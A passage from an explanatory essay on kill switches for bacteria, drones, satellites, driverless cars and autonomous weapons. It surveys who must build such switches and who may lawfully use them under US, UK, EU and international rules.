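Selection can spread the fault even before any cells escape. Few genes switch off completely, so cells with a working switch may make a little toxin and grow more slowly. Suppose one cell in a million has a broken switch, and such cells gain 10 per cent on the others in each generation. They will make up half the population after about 145 generations, which is two days at 20 minutes each. A switch that tested well on the first day would therefore be broken in most cells a week later.

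A second toxin gene helps less than you would expect from multiplying the failure rates. If each switch is broken in one cell in a million, both should be broken in one in a trillion. But cells that have lost the first switch may grow faster and take over the culture, and then only the second switch protects against escape. Biologists can delay this by reducing the leak, so that a working switch slows the cell's growth less, and by regularly starting new cultures from a tested frozen stock.

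### Where machines differ from microbes

Machines can avoid evolving as bacteria do by checking their software before they copy it. A machine can calculate a short fingerprint of the file, compare it with the correct fingerprint, and stop if the two differ. Bacteria also correct many copying errors, but once a mutation is established they have no original to check against. If the machine's check works, a broken safeguard does not pass to its descendants. But the check can fail, and a machine that copies itself without checking may gain the same advantage as a cell with a broken toxin gene.

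Shared faults are a greater danger in machines than in cells. A mutation normally breaks the kill switch in one cell and needs many generations to spread, whereas a mistake in the original software is present in every copy from the start. A fingerprint check would not catch the mistake, because the faulty file would match the original exactly.

Machines also need materials that are harder to find. Many bacteria can live on whatever sugar or protein they come across, while a robot needs refined metals, motors and chips to copy itself. The supply of these parts is probably the most dependable limit on any self-copying robot that people might build in the near future.

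## Who must build the switch, and who may use it

A kill switch helps in an emergency only if the maker has built one and someone with the right to use it can be reached. The law requires only a few kinds of machine to have a way to be stopped, and it allows a small but growing number of officials to stop a machine that belongs to someone else.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, drifting sea mines sank ships not involved in the fighting. Hague Convention VIII, adopted in 1907, probably created the oldest legal duty to build an automatic stop into a weapon. According to the text published by the U.S. State Department, it bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

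Both rules work like a watchdog timer, because the loss of control itself starts the shutdown. In a current of one metre a second, a mine could drift 3.6 kilometres in the hour allowed. A drone would travel much further in that time, so a one-hour limit would be far too long for most modern machines.

How well countries obeyed the rule is hard to judge because it rarely bound them. The convention entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, but it applied only if every country in a war had joined it. The Dutch government's treaty record, Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, shows no ratification by Bulgaria, which fought in the First World War. Countries whose mines did not meet the rule had promised only to convert them "as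 soon as possible".

*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war. The convention covers only mines that explode on contact, so it leaves out modern ones that react to a ship's magnetism or sound. According to the history, the convention still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them.

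### Satellites that must be able to go silent

American rules for satellites take a similar approach. The older wording, in GPO's *§ 25.207 Cessation of emissions* (2014), requires every satellite to be able to stop transmitting. The maker can rely on a timer, a command from the ground or battery life, as long as the method ensures "definite cessation of emissions".

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, adopted a replacement on 22 July 2026. Its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) keeps the duty and extends it to ground stations. It also requires operators to secure satellite commands against unauthorised use. To help avoid collisions, each operator must name someone who is available at all hours and has authority to make operational decisions.

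Shutting off a satellite's radio under these rules stops it from interfering with other people's signals, but the satellite stays in orbit and can still hit something.

Amateur satellites face a stricter rule. They must be able to stop transmitting by remote command whenever the FCC orders it, according to the eCFR's *§ 97.207 Space station*, so a battery that will run down next year is not enough. This gives the regulator more control over a working satellite, but the command cannot reach one whose receiver has failed, which a timer could still silence. Because the two rules address different problems, a careful designer would include both a timer and a remote command.

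Companies that test experimental radio equipment with the public must collect the devices or make them inoperable when the trial ends. The FCC asks in its 2026 order whether that is practical for a satellite.

### Ordering driverless cars out of an area

California has gone further and given local officials a say over whole fleets. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions came into force on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes how an order works:

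1. A local emergency official sends the manufacturer a temporary boundary, for example around a fire.
2. Within two minutes of receiving it, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave the area.
3. Cars inside the boundary drive out, and no others may enter until the incident is over.
4. If a car breaks the restriction, the department can limit or suspend the company's permit.

The official draws the boundary but does not control the cars directly. This makes it harder for a corrupt official or a thief with an official's password to misuse the system, but it also makes the system dependent on the company. The rules therefore require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to give them access to a manual override.

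The two minutes cover only giving the instruction. Clearing the area takes longer. A car 500 metres inside the boundary needs another minute to get out at 30 kilometres an hour, if the road is open. A car that has lost its link may not get the instruction, and then somebody has to walk up to it and use the override.

An order to leave makes more sense here than an order to stop, because a stopped car could block a fire engine.

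### Drones and military weapons

EU Regulation 2019/945 requires manufacturers to build in a response to a lost link for untethered drones in classes C1 to C3, which cover most consumer drones above 250 grams. The drone must either recover the link or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people.

A 2020 amendment added class C5, for drones that fly over closed-off ground in populated areas. Its requirements come close to a legal definition of a kill switch. The pilot of a C5 drone must have a way to end the flight that does not depend on the automatic flight controls. That method must force the drone down and prevent it from flying sideways under power.

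The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to turn the weapon's functions on and off. It is an internal policy, so the department can change it or grant waivers without congressional approval.

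| Rule | Who decides on a stop | Who carries it out | If the link is dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US satellites | Operator | Operator, or a timer or battery | A timer or battery still works |
| US amateur satellites | The FCC can order it | Operator | The command fails |
| California driverless cars | Local emergency officials | Manufacturer | Crews use the manual override |
| EU class C5 drones | Pilot | Pilot | The drone needs a separate fallback |
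| US autonomous weapons | Commander or operator | Operator, or the weapon itself | The weapon must break off outside its limits |

These duties help little unless someone checks the equipment. When Britain's aviation regulator approved the Airspeeder flights at Goodwood, it relied on a kill switch it had not inspected.

### Why bystanders may not jam or shoot

An operator can normally send a stop command to its own machine. But in the United States, almost every way of stopping someone else's drone is a crime unless an exemption applies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains.

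| Method | Law it may break |
|---|---|
| Intercepting the drone's signals to track it | Wiretap Act and a related surveillance law |
| Jamming or imitating its signals | Laws that protect radio stations and satellites |
| Breaking into its software | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| Shooting it down or seizing it | Laws against destroying or seizing aircraft |

These laws are reasonable, because jamming and stray bullets can harm bystanders. The law against destroying aircraft was plainly written with airliners in mind, but American law counts a drone as an aircraft too. FCC rules also forbid anyone to transmit to a satellite without the approval of its control centre.

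The ban on jamming may even prevent a company from jamming its own runaway fleet. Section 333 of the Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with the communications of any licensed or authorised station. In July 2026 the FCC's staff ruled that a company may jam its own equipment, but only to test counter-drone technology for government use and only if this causes no harmful interference to others. The ruling does not cover jamming in an emergency. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, argues that even the tests are unlawful, because a federal appeals court has read "any" communications to include one's own (Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026)).

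For a private operator, the built-in switch may be the only lawful way to stop a drone that no longer responds to its pilot, so the switch must be installed before the flight.

### Which officials may act in the United States

Four federal departments (Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Energy) had authority to act against drones, but ASIS International notes that they lacked the resources to deal with every drone. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended the authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and to prison agencies. The Act exempts these agencies from laws such as the Wiretap Act and the ban on destroying aircraft, according to Fox Rothschild's *Counter drone technology coming to your town* (2026). A joint rule from the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which took effect on 1 July 2026, sets the conditions for using this authority.

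Before a local police force can disable a drone, it needs:

- an officer or employee who has passed a two-week residential course (contractors cannot qualify, and prison staff can take a shorter course)
- equipment that meets the limits on two federal lists of approved technologies and systems
- an operations plan signed by a designated official, which can last up to 365 days at a permanent site such as a prison
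- an advance notice to the federal training centre with details of the operation

The officer must then judge that the drone poses a credible threat and choose a proportionate response. The force has to tell the FAA within five minutes of activating the system, and report the results and any unintended consequences within 48 hours.

These conditions suit a planned event much better than an unexpected fly-away. By 1 July the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies. More officers have presumably qualified since, but in most towns an officer who sees a runaway drone still has no authority to bring it down. A separate free online course qualifies officers only to detect and track drones and warn their operators.

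The Congressional Research Service writes mainly about malicious drones, but the federal wording it quotes refers to the threat an aircraft poses rather than its pilot's intent, so a broken delivery drone heading for a crowd could qualify as a threat. The rule also requires a proportionate response, and one stray unit in a fleet would not normally justify jamming 200 healthy ones.

### The argument over police jammers

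Police also need permission to transmit. On 2 July 2026, FCC staff gave qualifying agencies permission to use approved systems nationwide for 180 days. If that period began the same day, it would end on 29 December. The agencies' underlying authority lasts until 31 December 2031, according to the FCC (2026).

CTIA asked the FCC in August to reconsider. It says that Congress exempted the police from several laws but not from Section 333, and that the FCC cannot add that exemption itself. The FCC's staff had relied on derivative immunity, the principle that someone who acts for the federal government can share its legal protection, but CTIA argues that local police act for themselves.

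That looks like a serious objection, because the joint rule leaves the radio questions to the FCC. But Congress authorised these agencies to disrupt drones by radio, and a strict reading of Section 333 would make much of that authority useless.

CTIA also wants police to notify or coordinate with affected radio users before switching on a jammer, and to follow the "stop buzzer" rules for radio experiments. A stop buzzer is a person others can contact during a test who can end the transmission at once.

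### Police powers in Britain

Britain relies first on orders to the pilot. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets a police constable require somebody to land a drone in certain circumstances. This works on a careless pilot but not on a fly-away, because the drone no longer responds to the pilot.

Police normally need a senior officer's authorisation under the Police Act 1997 to interfere with the drone directly. This authorisation makes otherwise unlawful interference with property or radio signals lawful. The 2021 law extended this to certain drone offences. Because the system is built around crime, it is hard to apply to a drone that flies away by accident. In Britain, too, anyone else who deliberately jams a radio signal commits an offence.

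### A stray delivery drone near an airport

This invented case follows the American rules. A delivery drone leaves its route six kilometres from a runway and flies straight towards the runway at 15 metres a second, so it will arrive in six minutes and 40 seconds. Its landing command and kill switch both fail. The times assumed for each handover are plausible.

| Handover | Why it takes time | Time since the fault | Distance left |
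|---|---|---|---|
| Drone to company computer | The software waits to avoid a false alarm | 0:10 | 5,850 m |
| Computer to remote pilot | The pilot is watching other drones | 0:40 | 5,400 m |
| Pilot to drone | The pilot orders a landing and waits for the drone to descend | 1:00 | 5,100 m |
| Pilot to supervisor | Cutting the power over houses needs a second approval | 2:00 | 4,200 m |
| Company to control tower | Someone has to find the number and explain where the drone is | 3:30 | 2,850 m |
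| Tower to airport police | The police ask what the drone is and who owns it | 4:30 | 1,950 m |
| Police to certified officer | The officer has to reach the equipment | 6:30 | 150 m |
| Officer to drone | The officer judges the threat and acts | 7:00 | None: it arrived 20 seconds ago |

At first, only the company knows that its drone is out of control. A standard airport radar may not pick up a small quadcopter until it is very close, so the tower depends on a phone call or on a pilot who happens to see the drone. If the drone broadcasts Remote ID, airport police can read its position and serial number, but they still need to find somebody at the company who can act.

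The company decides whether to cut the drone's power, the tower decides what to do with the aeroplanes, and the certified officer decides whether to use force. Nobody is in charge of all three decisions. The most serious mistake in the table is that the company tries everything else before it calls the tower. If it had called as soon as the landing command failed, the controllers would have known after two and a half minutes instead of three and a half. They can hold departures and send arriving aircraft around to prevent a collision, even if nobody has stopped the drone.

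Only the company can send its drones a stop command, because only it holds the codes. The police can jam or shoot if they meet all the conditions, but jamming beside a runway could also affect the aeroplanes it is meant to protect. The five-minute deadline for telling the FAA would be much too long here, since the drone covers 4.5 kilometres in that time. If the airport has no certified officer on duty, the options in the last two rows of the table are unavailable and the drone keeps flying.

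Someone injured by a runaway delivery drone would probably claim first against the delivery company, and would usually have to show that it had been careless. If a faulty part caused the fly-away, the company or the victim could pursue the maker. In Britain, by contrast, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 generally makes an aircraft's owner pay for damage it does on the ground, even without proof of negligence.

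Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses when nothing belonging to the claimant is damaged, so the airlines might have to bear much of the cost of delays from a closed runway. If the police bring the drone down on a parked car, they should record the damage in their 48-hour report, but the report does not determine who pays for it.

Borrowing from California's rules for cars, a delivery company could cheaply keep a phone line that somebody answers within 30 seconds and have its computer alert the tower automatically. If the alert came ten seconds after the fault, controllers would have six and a half minutes to respond.

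### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty requires autonomous weapons in general to have an off switch. Countries have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the 1996 limits on landmines.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026.

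About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiating a treaty to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

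The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. All three have long argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. The argument has some merit, since a commander who releases a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians breaks the law whatever the weapon's software does. But existing law does not specify how quickly these weapons must stop when they lose their link, whereas the 1907 convention set a time limit for one kind of mine.

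Support for deactivation as good practice is wider than support for a treaty. In 2023 the United States led a political declaration that calls for safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Dozens of countries have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. The UN expert group, which works by consensus, also agreed in 2023 that limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates can help keep it within the law. Either text could lead to a duty to build in deactivation, but the new instrument has not been written yet.

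Every one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. Russian objections over procedure forced the conference to cancel some of its formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026), a Greek news report. Negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. At least 35 of them are not members of the convention, so they have no vote in Geneva.

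Some observers and former military officials now want countries to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single state could block them. The treaty banning cluster bombs was negotiated that way. It is weaker because the United States and Russia stayed out, and the same could well happen with a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The case for a compulsory remote shut-off

Some machines must already have a remote stop, and lawmakers could extend this requirement to every autonomous machine above a certain weight or speed. The main argument for doing so is that makers who compete on price will tend to leave the switch out. A second radio and battery add cost and weight to every drone, and they usually protect strangers under its path rather than whoever pays for them.

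A common rule would also help emergency crews, who could learn one procedure instead of one for each maker. A machine with a working switch can often land in a controlled way, but if police have to jam or shoot it, they have less choice about where it comes down.

### The case against it

A switch that works on every machine is also a target for attackers. One flaw in DJI's servers exposed thousands of robot vacuums. If the law required a remote shut-off in all delivery robots, an attacker who broke into the system could stop them all at once.

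Makers can misuse a switch as well. In 2023 Polish security researchers said they had found software in Newag trains that stopped the trains from running after a stay at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied it. A government might order a shut-off for political reasons, for instance to ground drones filming a protest. The American police rule addresses this risk by forbidding officers to use their powers solely to disrupt people exercising their First Amendment rights, such as speech and assembly. Another danger is that nobody accepts responsibility for a restriction, as has happened with the Starlink speed limit that hit Ukraine's own drones in October 2026.

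Even if nobody abuses the switch, a machine that needs regular permission from its maker's servers may become useless to its owner when the maker goes bankrupt. A person who wants to use a drone for harm can remove the switch or build a drone without one, so a law requiring switches would mostly affect honest people. That objection is weaker for runaways than for attacks, because honest operators' machines malfunction too.

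How these arguments balance depends largely on how likely a mass shutdown is. Suppose a compulsory switch prevents ten accidents a year that would each cost $1 million, and a malicious shutdown of every machine would cost $2 billion. The switch saves $10 million a year, so it is worth having only if the chance of such a shutdown is below

$10 million / $2 billion = 0.5 per cent a year

The figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones for the chance of a mass shutdown.

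Dividing the machines into 100 groups with separate keys makes a single national disaster very unlikely, provided that the keys do not share a weakness. It does not change the average loss if each key has the same 0.5 per cent risk, because there are then 100 chances a year of losing $20 million instead of one chance of losing $2 billion. However, a legitimate stop for the whole country then takes 100 commands.

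### Who should hold the switch

Much of the dispute is about who controls the switch, and the law can separate the duty to build it from the right to use it. California did this with phones in 2014. Smartphones sold there since July 2015 must have a remote lock against theft, but the owner can turn it off, and a government agency normally needs a court order to use the lock to cut off somebody's service.

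Owner control works better against theft than against runaway machines. The owner of a stolen phone wants to lock it, but the operator of a runaway drone may not know that anything is wrong, or may hesitate to destroy an expensive aircraft. California's arrangement for driverless cars addresses this by letting officials give the order while the company keeps the controls. The arrangement fails if the company does not answer, so the 30-second deadline for answering matters as much as the boundary itself.

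The case for a compulsory switch also depends on the machine. A robot vacuum can do little damage outside its owner's home, and a button on top will stop it. A button on the 95-kilogram Airspeeder would not be enough, because nobody could reach it at 8,000 feet.
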